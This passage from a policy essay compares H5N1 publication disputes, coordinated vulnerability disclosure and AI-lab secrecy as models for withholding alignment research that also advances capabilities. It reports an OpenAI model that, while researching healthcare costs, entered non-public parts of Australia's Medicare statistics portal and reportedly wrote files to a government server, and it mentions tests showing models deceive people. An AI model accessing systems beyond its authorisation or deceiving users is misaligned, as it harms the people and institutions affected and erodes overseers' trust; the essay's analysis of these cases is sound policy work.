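None of this was in place when the journals needed it for the H5N1 papers. The Microsoft team also had an easier case. The DNA companies most needed the result, and they had their updates before the paper came out, so only scientists who wanted to check or extend the work had to apply. Surveillance laboratories would have needed the H5N1 details for their daily work, possibly at short notice.

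It is too early to call the system a success. A journal has accepted it and researchers have a way to request the material, but its success will depend on how quickly the committee answers, how often it refuses people with good reasons, and whether anyone leaks the material. A leak might be hard to detect. Microsoft presents the system as a model for other fields, which is plausible where the dangerous part of a result is a file with access that can be restricted.

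### Separating an alignment finding from its recipe

Some alignment results have a part of this kind and others do not, as these four invented examples show:

| Alignment result | What the authors could leave out | Who would still need it |
|---|---|---|
| A test showing that models deceive people in certain situations | The test questions | Developers and outside testers |
| A model trained to misbehave so that researchers can study it | The model and its training data | Teams that test safeguards |
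| A training method that makes models more honest | The training procedure | Every developer whose models might deceive people |
| An account of how a common part of language models works | Very little | Other interpretability researchers |

The first two are closest to the screening study. The public doesn't need to see the questions to learn that models deceive people, and keeping the questions private also makes the test harder to cheat. Sharing them with a few dozen recipients might be enough.

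The training method's recipe is the part that protects people. A company that reads only that honesty improved by half cannot use that result to make its own models more honest. But it does learn that such a method exists, and Google's experience with its circuits suggests that this may be enough to start a search. Redaction would then delay the safety benefit and still give rivals a hint about where to look.

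The account of a common component can hardly be split into findings and methods. H3's designers worked from a description of what induction heads do and wrote their own code. If the Anthropic team had published that description but withheld its data and software, H3's designers would still have had the part they used, while other interpretability researchers would have found the work harder to check.

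A capability side effect is sometimes easier to remove than the alignment result. Suppose a team finds that a method for making models more honest also cuts the cost of training, but only with certain settings. The team could publish the method with different settings that give the same honesty without the saving. This is closer to redesigning the result than to redacting it, and it works only if the two effects are separate. Rivals may also find the saving by trying other settings.

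### Who would vet the recipients

IBBIS can learn a lot from an applicant's employer and stated purpose, because a scientist who wants to improve DNA screening has no legitimate reason to make a toxin. The committee would learn much less from an AI company's stated purpose, since the company could also use an alignment method to make its systems more capable. The committee would have to predict that second use, which the company may not have planned yet.

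An agreement could forbid that second use, but it would be difficult to enforce. Engineers cannot forget a method they have read, and anyone checking for violations would need to inspect the company's training runs. A company could also discover a similar method independently and have no way to prove it. A nonprofit with an endowment could store the files, but it would have little power over a company worth hundreds of billions of dollars.

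The committee could instead favour university researchers, who usually cannot afford to train the largest models. These researchers could check whether a method works, which matters because few people in the field test each other's claims. But they could not apply the method to the models that most need it, and some will later take jobs at AI companies. Experts from the leading companies would be the best judges of how a method affects capability, but they would also gain the most from reading it. A government body would have no product to sell, though it might want its own country's companies to stay ahead.

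The H5N1 dispute is a reason to settle these questions before there is a result to share. In 2012, officials had about three months to agree on who counted as a responsible scientist, and other researchers already had the papers. AI developers could choose a vetting body, write the agreement and pay for the system now, and try it first on something fairly harmless, such as a set of private test questions.

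### Review before the research or before publication

Early review works best when researchers are aiming for the dangerous result. Both flu teams wanted to know whether H5N1 could spread between mammals, so a reviewer could have seen the danger in the proposals. Similarly, when an alignment team plans to test safeguards by training a model to deceive people, reviewers can ask beforehand where the model will run and who will be able to copy it.

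Capability side effects are much harder to foresee, as early work on RLHF showed. Nobody studying induction heads had proposed a new kind of language model either. A rule against alignment research that might improve capability would either miss such cases or restrict most of the field.

Suppose, to use invented numbers, that 10 in every 1,000 projects will have a serious side effect. Reviewers who see only the proposals recognise half of these and wrongly stop 10% of the others, so they prevent 5 harmful projects and lose 99 harmless ones. Reviewers who see the finished results recognise 80% and wrongly hold back 3%, so they catch 8 harmful results and delay about 30 harmless ones. The later review is more accurate, and its mistakes do less damage to harmless projects because the work is finished and can be published later. But by the time of that review, the researchers, their colleagues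 and perhaps a conference audience know the result.

Reviewers also have more control over biology than over AI. Work on dangerous viruses needs special laboratories, and much of it depends on government grants. AI companies pay for their own research, and a student can study a small model without anyone's permission. The 2026 policy on pathogens would cover neither if the government applied it to AI unchanged, because it works through federal funding and exempts most computational work.

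The policy's rule for unexpected results may be more useful. If an alignment experiment produced a capability gain above a set size, an AI company could require the team to stop and report it before telling the rest of the company. The company could base the threshold on the policy's test of what experts would expect with a non-trivial likelihood, but apply it to the finished method rather than the proposal. Only a handful of people would know the result when the team reported it, whereas many people had seen the flu papers. The company would still need someone who does not benefit from the gain to judge the report.

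## Warning those who can fix the problem first: coordinated vulnerability disclosure

The fifth condition is that somebody uses the time gained by withholding a result. In 2011 the US advisory board on H5N1 hoped to give vaccine developers a head start, but no developer had committed to using it. Computer security researchers make it more likely that the time is used, because they warn whoever can repair a flaw and say when they will publish.

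### From private report to publication

A vulnerability is a flaw in software or hardware that lets outsiders do things they should not be able to do, such as reading someone's private files. Coordinated disclosure of a vulnerability usually has five steps:

1. The finder reports the flaw privately to the maker, with enough detail to reproduce it. The deadline runs from this report.
2. The maker confirms that the flaw is real and judges how serious it is.
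3. The maker writes and tests a patch, sometimes with the finder's help.
4. The maker releases the patch, and users install it.
5. The finder publishes the details, either some time after the patch or when the deadline passes.

Some makers never answer. *An Overview of the Coordination Process*, from the CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC) at Carnegie Mellon University, explains that some finders then give notice and publish anyway. Others ask for help from CERT/CC, which tries to reach the maker itself and plans to publish 45 days after its first attempt, even if the maker still doesn't reply.

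Other makers answer but refuse to fix the flaw. In such cases, Project Zero (2019), a Google team that looks for flaws in widely used products, publishes its report with an assessment of the maker's response. If the maker doesn't consider the flaw a security problem, the team treats it as an ordinary bug, which anyone may discuss.

Organisations disagree about who besides the maker should learn of a vulnerability before the public does. Under its *Vulnerability Disclosure Policy*, CERT/CC also tells trusted people who can contribute to a solution, and sometimes the operators of critical infrastructure. Project Zero by default tells only the maker, because it found that wider sharing led to leaks, slower patches and arguments about whom to include. US officials faced much the same difficulties with the H5N1 papers.

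### How the deadline came about

In the 1990s, supporters of "full disclosure" wanted anyone who found a security flaw to publish it immediately, so that users could protect themselves and software makers would be embarrassed into fixing it quickly. Their opponents wanted flaws kept secret until a patch existed, because criminals also read the announcements and could use them to attack users, who often had no defense. But secrecy let makers take as long as they liked to write a patch.

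CERT/CC (2000) announced a compromise in a post to Bugtraq, a mailing list where many people practised full disclosure. From 9 October 2000, it would publish every flaw 45 days after it was reported, whether or not a patch existed, with exceptions for unusual circumstances. Alan Paller of the SANS Institute, which trains security staff, complained to Government Technology that "the bad guys don't need 45 days", but he also thought CERT/CC would face criticism whatever it did. Elias Levy, who ran Bugtraq, attributed the change to young programmers at CERT/CC who had grown up with full disclosure.

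CERT/CC still uses 45 days. It considers this a tough deadline for a large organisation and doubts that a shorter one would help. It may publish sooner if attackers are already using the flaw, and later if the fix requires a change to a technical standard. It also argues that waiting for a patch before publishing would not keep flaws secret, because frustrated finders publish on their own to force makers to act. An end date therefore helps with the second condition too, because people are more willing to stay silent when they know for how long.

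### Why a deadline gives the maker a reason to act

The maker pays for a patch, but its users suffer most of the harm if there isn't one. While the flaw stays secret, the maker loses little by waiting. Once there is a publication date, the maker has to expect that both customers and attackers will learn about the flaw. The finder has to keep to the date even if the patch is late, or the maker could prolong the silence by working slowly.

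Before Project Zero, Google's researchers spent more than a decade letting software makers choose when to disclose flaws. Many flaws took over six months to fix, and some were never fixed. Project Zero's 90-day deadline produced better results. By July 2025, the team had 2,131 reports under deadline marked new or fixed, and it had published only 95 of them without a patch.

From February 2015, the team could also give a maker 14 extra days if it promised a patch within that time. Of the 1,927 flaws the team counted from this period, makers fixed 1,629 within 90 days. They fixed 238 of the other 298 in the next two weeks, which suggests they were working to the deadline.

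These figures have no comparison group, and software makers had other reasons to get faster over those years. Project Zero also acknowledges that some makers prioritized its reports over others that had no deadline, so part of the improvement may have come from delaying fixes for flaws that other people reported.

### Does publication speed up fixes?

*An Empirical Analysis of Software Vendors' Patch Release Behavior* (Arora, Krishnan and colleagues, 2010) compared how quickly vendors patched public flaws and flaws that were still private. It estimated that disclosure made a patch nearly two and a half times as likely at any given moment. For example, raising a vendor's daily chance of releasing a patch from 1% to 2.5% would cut the average wait from 100 days to 40.

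The Shape of Code (2016), a blog on software engineering data, plotted the study's data from 2001 to 2003 and found that the raw curves did not fit the common belief that publicity speeds up patches. Raw curves can mislead, though, because if finders report the most serious flaws privately and makers rush to fix those, privately reported flaws will seem to be patched faster even if publicity helps. Arora and colleagues' statistical model was meant to separate such influences, so their estimate is the better guide, but it depends on whether they measured the right influences.

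The study is also indirect evidence about deadlines, because it measures what happens after publication, whereas a deadline is meant to get the flaw patched before publication. Project Zero's record is more direct evidence, though it has no comparison group.

### How often two people find the same flaw

A private report protects users only while attackers don't know about the flaw, so the right deadline depends on how often other people rediscover flaws. Two studies from 2017 estimated different rates.

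Researchers at RAND, an American policy institute, obtained data on more than 200 flaws, many of them still unknown to the public. They estimated that the chance of someone else finding a given flaw was about 5.7% a year, and that a flaw stayed out of public view for 6.9 years on average. On those figures, someone who keeps a flaw secret can expect it to stay secret for years.

In *Taking Stock*, Herr, Schneier and Morris (2017) studied more than 2,600 flaws reported to software makers and counted how many had been found independently more than once. The share was 12.7% overall, 10.8% for Chrome, 14% for Firefox and 21.9% for Android. For Chrome and Android, more than 60% of the repeat discoveries came within a month of the first.

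The first version of the paper reported that 15% to 20% of flaws had a second finder within a year, compared with about 6% in the RAND study, according to The Hill's *Study shows hacking techniques harder to keep secret than first thought*. In *What You See Is What You Get*, Herr and Schneier (2017) then acknowledged two mistakes. Many of the apparent repeat discoveries for Chrome had come from Google's automatic testing software or from one person reporting twice. The corrections lowered the rates for Chrome and Firefox by about three percentage points.

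Even the corrected figures differ from RAND's by more than it looks, because repeat findings come so early. At RAND's rate of 5.7% a year, about 0.5% of flaws would have a second finder within a month. For Chrome, the figure is at least 6.5% (60% of 10.8%), or thirteen times as many.

The results probably differ because the two teams studied different flaws. RAND's flaws came from people who wanted to keep them secret and use them, and who would value flaws that were hard to find. Herr and colleagues studied flaws in popular products that many people search, often for a reward. Neither study measured how often criminals find a flaw that an honest researcher has already reported, which matters most for setting a disclosure deadline. Both studies also predate AI systems that can search for flaws.

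### AI finds flaws faster than people can fix them

In April 2026 Anthropic had a model, Claude Mythos Preview, that was unusually good at finding software flaws. Under Project Glasswing, the company gave it first to organisations that could repair important software, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation, rather than releasing it to everyone (Anthropic, 2026). The project extended the practice of warning defenders first from individual flaws to a tool for finding them.

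Members initially had to keep their findings within the programme, which protected the findings but kept them from others who needed them, such as volunteers who maintain free software. Quartz (2026) reports that in May Anthropic changed the terms to let members share findings and tools with regulators, software maintainers and the public, provided they followed responsible disclosure standards. In October Anthropic opened a wider programme for security professionals, with three levels of access.

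Anthropic also used its own models to search open-source software, which anyone can read and reuse. Anthropic (2026) keeps a public count of the results:

| Stage | Findings by 2 November 2026 |
|---|---|
| Possible flaws found by the models | 37,966 |
| Reviewed by outside security firms | 6,376 |
| Confirmed by those firms | 6,009 |
| Reported to maintainers | 5,087 |
| Acknowledged by maintainers | 3,635 |
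| Patched | 629 |

Maintainers had patched only about 12% of the vulnerabilities reported to them. However, Anthropic had sent 3,225 of the reports directly, without the outside firms' review, so some may be false alarms, and maintainers had not had long to deal with the newest ones. Anthropic says human review limits how much it can report, and maintainers then have to find time for everything that gets through. A project may therefore have someone responsible for repairs and still be unable to fix vulnerabilities while they are secret.

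The backlog also affected Anthropic's deadlines. In November the company admitted that it still had not published some serious flaws more than 90 days after reporting them, and gave the maintainers another 30 days. VulnCheck, a security company, had already criticised Anthropic's policy for being inconsistent about how soon after a patch the company would publish, and for leaving room to change deadlines. The extra time may well have spared users some attacks, but maintainers who see deadlines pass without consequences have less reason to hurry next time.

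The US government has set up Gold Eagle, a programme to coordinate reports of flaws. Experts cited in *AI-powered vulnerability clearinghouse faces deep skepticism, major challenges* (Geller, 2026) said that officials had promised too much, but that the programme could help organisations decide what to patch first.

### Shorter deadlines from 2027

Project Zero changed its deadline on 13 November 2026. Under its old policy, it published vulnerability details 30 days after a patch if the software's maker had released one within 90 days. Silvanovich (2026) explains in *Policy and Disclosure* that the team will now publish a fixed number of days after its report to the maker, whether or not there is a patch. Anthropic announced its own changes three days later in *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026).

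| Organisation | Deadline in late 2026 | Announced change | If attackers are already using the flaw |
|---|---|---|---|
| CERT/CC | 45 days | | May publish sooner |
| Project Zero | 90 days | 60 days from 2 February 2027, 30 days from 3 January 2028 | 7 days |
| Anthropic | 90 days | From 1 January 2027, 30 days for serious flaws and 45 for others | 7 days |

Both organisations think that AI has made rediscovery more likely. Anthropic says that when one model can find a flaw, another is increasingly likely to find it too, and that it already sees more repeat findings. Anthropic gives no rate, so nobody can yet compare the increase with the 2017 studies.

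Shorter deadlines can either reduce or increase the risk of attack. Suppose, for illustration, that attackers have a 10% chance each month of finding a flaw that a researcher has reported. If the maker takes three months to patch it, the chance that attackers find it before then is 27% (1 − 0.9³). If a shorter deadline leads the maker to patch it in one month, the chance falls to 10%. But if the maker still needs three months and the researcher publishes after one, attackers can read about the flaw for two months before there is a patch.

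Software makers raised this objection with Project Zero. They also feared that a strict deadline would lead them to fix minor flaws before serious ones reported by others, and that some makers would give up on deadlines they could not meet. Project Zero therefore chose to shorten the deadline in stages. Writing for the software company Red Hat, Fox (2026) argues in *Responsible disclosure in the age of Vulnpocalypse* that a process that depends on people and trust is still needed despite the speed of AI.

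Project Zero and Anthropic disagree about whether to delay publishing technical details once a patch is out. Attackers can compare the old and new versions of a program to find what the patch fixed. Silvanovich says AI has made this so quick that waiting no longer protects users and can give them a false sense of security. Anthropic will still generally wait 30 days, down from 45, before publishing full details, so that users have time to install the patch.

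Project Zero's new rule sometimes leads to later publication than the old one. If a maker releases a patch on day 47, the team now publishes on day 90 instead of day 77, unless the maker asks for an earlier date. But nobody has to decide anymore whether a flaw counts as fixed. The team used to negotiate this with makers, sometimes several times for one report, and it now finds several flaws a week in products where it once found a few a year.

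### Reporting flaws in AI systems

Many harmful behaviours of AI models are not security flaws in the usual sense, and people who discover them often have nowhere to report them. In *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (2025), Longpre, Klyman and colleagues proposed three changes. Researchers would use a standard report form and follow agreed rules when testing a system. AI companies would accept reports on a broad range of flaws and promise not to take legal action against people who followed the rules. A shared system would pass each report to everyone affected, since other companies' models may have the same flaw.

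AI developers have only partly adopted coordinated disclosure. Anthropic has a separate policy for flaws that outside researchers report to it. Anthropic's *Reporting structure for vulnerabilities* goes further and calls for a process through which AI developers can tell each other about significant risks and how to reduce them. In the summer of 2025, Anthropic and OpenAI tested each other's public models for misaligned behaviour and published what they found. Both companies took part voluntarily, and neither could have used the exercise to set the other a deadline.

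A shared system would also have to decide what to tell the public at the start. In 2025 Project Zero began announcing, within a week of each report, that it had reported a flaw in a named product, without saying what the flaw was. The team wanted to shorten the delay between a supplier's fix and its arrival in other companies' products, and argued that such a notice does not help attackers because all complex software has flaws (Willis, 2025). By contrast, rivals learned from Google's zero-knowledge announcement about quantum circuits that a particular improvement was possible. A notice that a chatbot has an unspecified fault would be more like Project Zero's, and companies that build products on the chatbot could prepare for the fix.

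### OpenAI's notice to Australia

In 2026, OpenAI notified Australia 84 days after one of its models entered parts of a statistics portal for Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme, that the government says were not public. The model was researching Australian healthcare costs when it entered the portal on 18 June. OpenAI and the government gave different accounts of what it did there, according to Novaknown's *OpenAI Model Accessed Medicare Portal, Notified Australia 84 Days Later* (2026). OpenAI said that the model had reached combined health statistics and the names of internal files. The prime minister, Anthony Albanese, said that it had also written files to a government server, which investigators were still examining in September. Neither side had evidence that the model had seen any patient's records.

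Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's agent got into a Medicare portal in June* (2026) assembled a timeline from news reports and OpenAI's own account. It has three separate delays:

- For about eight weeks, OpenAI did not know what had happened. It found the activity in mid-August while reviewing older records after another incident.
- For about four weeks more, OpenAI investigated without telling the Australian government. On 10 September it sent an email to a public inbox at Services Australia, the agency that runs the portal.
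- Staff read the email the next day but did not contact OpenAI for details until 22 September. They had told the country's cyber security agency on 15 September.

The public learned of the breach on 24 September. Albanese said OpenAI had taken "way too long" (Kobie, 2026, *Australian prime minister says it took 'way too long'*). OpenAI said it had wanted to finish its investigation and send a detailed account, but conceded that it should have shared its early findings sooner. *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (Information Age, 2026) describes delays by the government too.

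In coordinated disclosure, the maker hears about a flaw first and the public waits. Services Australia could repair the portal, but it knew nothing about the breach for the 84 days before the email. Those 84 days shouldn't be compared to a 90-day deadline, which limits how long the public waits. The practice suggests that OpenAI should have sent a short warning to a person responsible for security in August, and the details later.

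Coordinated disclosure normally relies on an independent finder to set a deadline for a maker that would rather wait. In this case, OpenAI discovered misconduct by its own model, so the finder had a reason to keep quiet and nobody else knew enough to set a deadline. An AI company that discovers a dangerous failure in its own model is in the same position. The deadline for such failures would have to come from outside the company, for example from a law or contract that requires notice within a few days of discovery, and someone would have to be able to inspect the company's records.

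### Failures in a particular model

Coordinated disclosure suits some alignment findings well. If a university researcher discovers that a company's chatbot deceives people in certain situations, the company can retrain the model, add a monitor or withdraw the feature. The researcher could send the company the test cases, give it 90 days and then publish. The fifth condition would hold because the company would know about the problem and have a reason to fix it before publication.

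Several steps would be harder than with ordinary software. A chatbot can give different answers to the same request, so the company may fail to reproduce the problem. The company and the researcher may also be unable to tell whether a fix has worked, since retraining can remove the deception from the researcher's examples and leave it elsewhere. Project Zero stopped making publication depend on whether a flaw was fixed because even for ordinary programs it was too hard to settle whether a fix counted. A publication date set in advance would avoid the same argument about a model.

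Many models may also share the same failure. Anthropic's *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure for Claude-discovered vulnerabilities* handles the equivalent in software by aiming to warn everyone affected before publication. Warning ten AI companies would mean many more people could leak the finding, and a common deadline would be riskiest for the company slowest to fix the problem. Downloadable models pose a further problem because the maker can release a better version but cannot recall the old copies, so some users will remain exposed however long the researcher waits.

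A deep failure might take years of research to correct, far longer than any disclosure deadline now in use. A deadline could still help, because the company would have to restrict the model's uses or explain to customers why it had not. Silvanovich similarly urges makers to prepare measures other than patches, in case attackers find a flaw first. If even restricting the model's uses would take more than 90 days, the researcher could agree to an extension in advance, as CERT/CC does for changes to standards.

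### When there is no maker and no patch

Coordinated disclosure is a poor fit for alignment research that advances capabilities as a side effect. If a researcher finds a method that makes models more honest and also much cheaper to train, there is no faulty product and no company responsible for fixing one.

A private warning could also backfire, because an AI company could use the method described in it. A software maker can do little with a report about its own product except repair the flaw. This risk is a further reason for caution about borrowing disclosure rules from computer security, which Shevlane and Dafoe had warned against for other reasons.

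The deadline would also lose its force. It pressures a software maker because publication without a patch would embarrass the company and endanger its customers. Publishing a cheaper training method would not harm any AI company in this way, and most would welcome it.

The closest thing to a patch would be a safeguard that makes faster progress less dangerous, such as a better test for deception or a reliable monitor for more capable models. Unless somebody agrees to build it, setting a disclosure deadline only delays the harm by a few months.

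### Choosing when the silence ends

An embargo on a capability side effect has no natural end, so the researcher has to choose one. There are at least four candidates:

| The embargo ends when | Advantage | Weakness |
|---|---|---|
| A fixed date arrives | Everyone can check it | Nobody may be ready |
| Another group publishes the result | The silence no longer protects anyone | Rivals may use the result without publishing it |
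| A named safeguard is ready | The time has a purpose | The safeguard may never be ready |
| Public models reach a set level of capability without the result | Publication then adds less | People will dispute the measurement |

Readiness of a safeguard is the closest match to the fifth condition, but it needs to be backed by a fixed publication date. Otherwise the team building the safeguard could delay publication by working slowly, as software makers did before there were deadlines. The date also has to fit the team's schedule. Under a twelve-month embargo, a team that needs eight months to build a monitor will finish four months before publication if it starts at once. If other work delays its start by six months, publication will come two months before the monitor is ready.

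The default also matters. Navaie's proposed committee would set a date for reconsidering each restriction, but a busy committee could renew it every time. Under a rule like Project Zero's, the result would come out on that date unless someone made a case for an extension. Exceptions can stay rare. Google had extended Project Zero's deadlines in only 10 of 2,103 cases by July 2025. The slowest of these took 216 days from report to publication and involved flaws in computer processors, which are much harder to repair than programs. Publishing by default is riskier for a side effect than for a software flaw, because software flaws usually have a patch by the deadline and a published training method cannot be withdrawn. A result that could do exceptional harm should probably stay unpublished by default, with an outside reviewer required to justify each renewal in writing.

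Anthropic's public record of software flaws uses a method that could make a long embargo easier for researchers. For each finding, it lists a hash, a short fingerprint calculated from the details that does not reveal them. When Anthropic later publishes the details, anyone can recalculate the hash and check that it matches. An alignment researcher could publish a hash on the day of a discovery and prove years later that the result was already complete. This would do what Breit promised physicists in 1940, without requiring an editor to keep the manuscript. It would not help a student who needs to show an employer what the work was about, and an entry with a revealing title could prompt others to begin the search that the embargo was meant to delay.

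## What happened when AI organisations withheld research

People who withhold results have to judge which ones are dangerous and do without the credit, money and criticism that publication brings. AI organisations have withheld research since at least 2018, so alignment researchers can test this sixth condition against precedents from AI rather than from physics or virology. The record is short, and much of it is still secret.

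### MIRI's closed research programme

In November 2018, MIRI made most of its work "nondisclosed-by-default". Its *2018 update* (2018) explains that results would stay internal unless someone explicitly decided to release them, usually because of a specific safety benefit. By May 2019, MIRI's *2018 in review* (2019) described the policy as covering its research overall. MIRI later moved away from technical research.

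MIRI was trying to find clear concepts for questions about AI that people could only discuss vaguely at the time. It could not tell whether success would advance AI capabilities, and it explained why by comparing its possible results to two areas of mathematics. Interval arithmetic keeps errors within known limits by calculating with upper and lower bounds. It does not make computers faster, so publishing it carries no risk of advancing capabilities. Probability theory does not by itself let a computer recognise a cat, but researchers relied on it to develop the methods that do. MIRI would want everyone to have its results if they turned out like interval arithmetic, but publishing them might do harm if they turned out like probability theory, and it might take five or ten years for anyone to see how.

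MIRI withheld results by default because it could not judge in advance which ones were harmless. This avoids hasty releases, but MIRI also loses the benefits of publishing the harmless results.

MIRI withheld its work partly for safety, but also because it wanted to spend its time on research instead of explanation and thought its half-formed ideas were of little use to outsiders. It had noticed, too, that its researchers avoided ideas whose consequences they had not yet thought through. They reported thinking more freely at closed retreats, where everyone knew that nothing would be shared outside.

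MIRI expected the policy to make it harder to recruit researchers, raise money and get useful criticism, and expected most of these drawbacks to apply in full. It had rejected such a policy years earlier because of them. MIRI kept hiring at first. In May 2019 it reported three new research staff and thought it would most likely make six to eight hires by the end of the year. The policy allowed at least one exception, for a researcher who joined in 2019 and announced that their own work would stay public by default.

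In December 2020 MIRI announced that the research programme it had begun in 2017 had largely failed, and that its leaders no longer had enough hope in the programme to make it their main effort. In 2024 MIRI put policy work and public communication ahead of research.

MIRI's judgement that the research failed doesn't settle how much secrecy contributed. The problem may have been too hard for anyone, or outside critics might have found the faults sooner. Much of the work remains unpublished, so outsiders also cannot check whether it would have advanced capabilities. If it failed as completely as MIRI thought, publishing it may have carried little risk.

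### GPT-2 and the students who copied it

OpenAI announced GPT-2 in February 2019 and published a paper and the smallest version of the model. It withheld the largest version, the training data and the training code because it feared that people would use the model to write fake news, impersonate others and produce spam. OpenAI released larger versions in May and August, and the full model, with 1.5 billion parameters, in November.

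Copying GPT-2 required money more than new ideas, because the paper described the design and the main improvement came from scale. In June Connor Leahy, a student in Munich, said he had trained a copy and would release it. He decided not to after talking to people at OpenAI and elsewhere. He still doubted that GPT-2 was dangerous, but he came to think that laboratories would be less willing to try caution again if outsiders immediately undercut a first attempt. His copy also turned out to be weaker than the original.

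Two recent Brown University master's graduates, Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, released their own version of GPT-2 in August. They had little experience with language models and estimated the computing cost at about $50,000. By then OpenAI had spoken with more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2. Leahy had followed something like the rule that Bostrom and colleagues recommend, but his restraint could not keep such a model private once so many others could build one.

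In November OpenAI reported that it had found no strong evidence of misuse, though its research partners had shown that extremist groups could adapt the model to write propaganda. OpenAI's own detector recognised about 95% of the full model's text, a rate the company considered too low to rely on the detector alone. Survey readers rated the full model's text 6.91 out of 10 for credibility, compared with 6.72 for text from the version about half the size.

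The survey suggests that the last three months of withholding protected very little, since anyone could already download the smaller model. The lack of observed misuse may mean that GPT-2 was never dangerous, or that misuse was too hard to spot. OpenAI had at least promised at the start to discuss its strategy again in six months, and it made its findings public. Critics accused it of exaggerating the danger for publicity, so withholding the model may have brought the company extra attention.

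### Conjecture's three levels of secrecy

Leahy later co-founded Conjecture, an alignment company in London, which published its policy on information hazards in July 2022. The company wanted its staff to be able to work on ideas that might speed up the development of powerful AI without those ideas leaking. It sorted projects into three levels. Only named individuals could know about a secret project, a defined group could know about a private one, and anyone could know about a public one.

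Conjecture published these rules, so other organisations could copy or criticise them without seeing the secret research. But nothing public shows how many projects Conjecture kept secret, for how long, or whether anyone else found the same results. Conjecture's investors could also benefit from the secrecy, whether or not the research was dangerous.

### Safety reasons and commercial reasons

OpenAI withheld GPT-4's size, its training method and the construction of its training data from the technical report it published in March 2023, citing the competitive landscape and the safety implications of large models. Ilya Sutskever, then the company's chief scientist, told The Verge that competition was the more important reason at the time, though he expected safety to become more important.

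Anthropic gave a safety reason. In a statement of its views that same month, it said it generally did not publish work on making AI systems more capable because it did not want to speed up progress. It did publish much of its alignment research. This is a clearer policy than withholding everything, but someone has to sort the results, and the induction-head paper shows how alignment work can help people design more capable models. The policy also protects Anthropic's products, and outsiders can't tell from the lack of publication which reason mattered more.

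Google DeepMind's restrictions are easier to classify. In April 2025 the Financial Times, citing seven current and former scientists, reported that the laboratory had made it harder to publish research (The Next Web, *DeepMind's new research restrictions threaten AI innovation, warns Iris.ai CEO* (2025)). The new rules were meant to keep a competitive edge and included a six-month embargo and a requirement for several approvals (*Google's DeepMind slows research publications to maintain AI edge* (2025)). The embargo applied to "strategic" papers on generative AI. One researcher quoted in the report could not imagine the company releasing the transformer papers now (Slashdot, *DeepMind is Holding Back Release of AI Research* (2025)).

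Researchers also said that DeepMind had held back work in which Google's own models performed worse, and work on weaknesses in OpenAI's models, according to Sherwood News' *Google's DeepMind is withholding AI research for competitive advantage*. There is no obvious safety reason to hide a poor score, but there could be one for delaying a report on a rival's weaknesses if the rival needed time to fix them. The six-month embargo could also serve safety or commercial purposes, though its stated aim was commercial.

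Analysts at the data firm Zeki suggest that DeepMind's tighter rules on publishing may have weakened one of its main attractions for researchers. Zeki found that DeepMind was adding about two researchers and advanced engineers for each one who left, compared with roughly 12 before (Fortune, 2026). But Anthropic, which also says it withholds capability research, added 22 for each one who left and attracted a quarter of the people leaving DeepMind. Researchers may mind secrecy less when they accept the reason for it, or they may have moved for pay or other reasons.

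Companies have also disclosed some information about capabilities without giving away their methods. In November 2026 OpenAI released data on how well its successive models predict text, which the AI commentator Zvi Mowshowitz called an excellent sign in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026). The data let outsiders follow the pace of progress but are not enough for a rival to build a better model. Google similarly published the resources its quantum attack would need without publishing the circuits. OpenAI's release carries some of the same risk of showing rivals what is possible.

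### The call to stop publishing ideas

Alignment researchers disagree about how much an individual should keep quiet. One has argued that almost any idea about AI might help the people building powerful systems more than the people trying to make them safe, and that researchers should therefore discuss ideas only in private with colleagues they trust. On this view, alignment has to succeed before capability reaches a dangerous level, so a result that helps alignment still does harm if it helps capability more, even if only a little. Even repeating a published idea can do harm by drawing attention to it. The researcher admitted that no system existed for sharing such work privately, and suggested that people keep their ideas to themselves in the meantime.

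In later replies, the same researcher took a milder position, saying that people should publish when the benefits outweigh the harms but that many were not weighing them at all. The researcher added that work on what goals an AI system should have would usually be safe to publish, whereas work on how to make a system adopt those goals is more likely to help capability researchers too.

Several critics replied that valuable capability ideas are much rarer than this argument assumes. People in AI have plenty of ideas, but most fail, and companies need experiments, often large ones, to find out which work. An alignment researcher who posts an untested idea would probably struggle to get anyone at a leading laboratory to try it.

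Another critic used a rough calculation to argue that safety research does little to speed up capability work. If capability researchers outnumber safety researchers by more than ten to one and the two groups are equally able, moving every safety researcher to capability work would speed it up by less than 10%. The accidental effects of safety research should be smaller still, so if ending publication slowed safety research by half, the field would give up a lot to avoid a small harm. An opponent cited RLHF, which in their view had turned OpenAI's text predictors into a useful product. Like Christiano's similar estimate, the calculation works for typical research but leaves out the rare result with a very large effect.

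Critics also feared that people who were afraid to publish would become afraid to think, and so would understand AI less well. MIRI had seen its own researchers censor their thoughts, but it believed they did so because they expected to publish, and would think more freely if they didn't have to. Both effects seem plausible. A closed group can relieve its members of this worry, but someone who follows the advice to keep quiet without such a group would have to worry alone.

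### How strong secrecy norms go wrong

One researcher who favoured secrecy when joining the field turned against it after seeing how it worked in practice. The researcher's main complaint was that if nobody outside a small circle can see an idea, nobody else can point out that it is wrong or has already been tried. People who think an idea is too dangerous to pursue also have little reason to search the literature for it. The researcher had several times heard of an idea that would supposedly advance capabilities a great deal, only to learn that it had been in print for years, with mixed results.

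Withholding research can give people an inflated sense of their work's importance. A new idea that would matter a lot if it were true usually turns out to be false, but an inventor who keeps it secret never finds out. After a few such ideas, they may conclude that dangerous discoveries are easy to make, and become even more secretive.

Status makes the problem worse. Someone who claims to have a dangerous idea appears brilliant and responsible, and nobody can prove otherwise without seeing the idea. Within an organisation, access to secrets becomes a mark of rank, and the people at the top usually decide what counts as a secret. They can then defend a decision by saying they cannot share the reasons for it. A dishonest leader could also use secrecy rules to isolate critics or threaten whistleblowers.

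These are one person's observations and don't show how often any of this happens. They fit the botulinum case, in which withheld details kept other laboratories from correcting a mistaken claim about danger. They also suggest that MIRI's closed retreats could have both helped and harmed its research, by producing more ideas while leaving fewer people to reject the bad ones.

The researcher would withhold an idea only if it passed four tests:

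- Strong evidence shows that it advances capabilities more than a typical paper at a leading AI conference.
- It works on real systems at large scale.
- AI researchers don't already know about it.
- It has no particular benefit for safety.

The first three tests would stop people from treating every clever thought as a hazard. However, a small alignment group may not be able to afford the experiments, and running them means doing capability research. The last test is too strict for this problem. It would require a researcher to publish a method that makes models much cheaper to train if the method also made them even slightly more honest. The invented example given earlier handles such a case better because it compares the harm avoided with the alignment progress lost.

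### Kokotajlo's case against secret development

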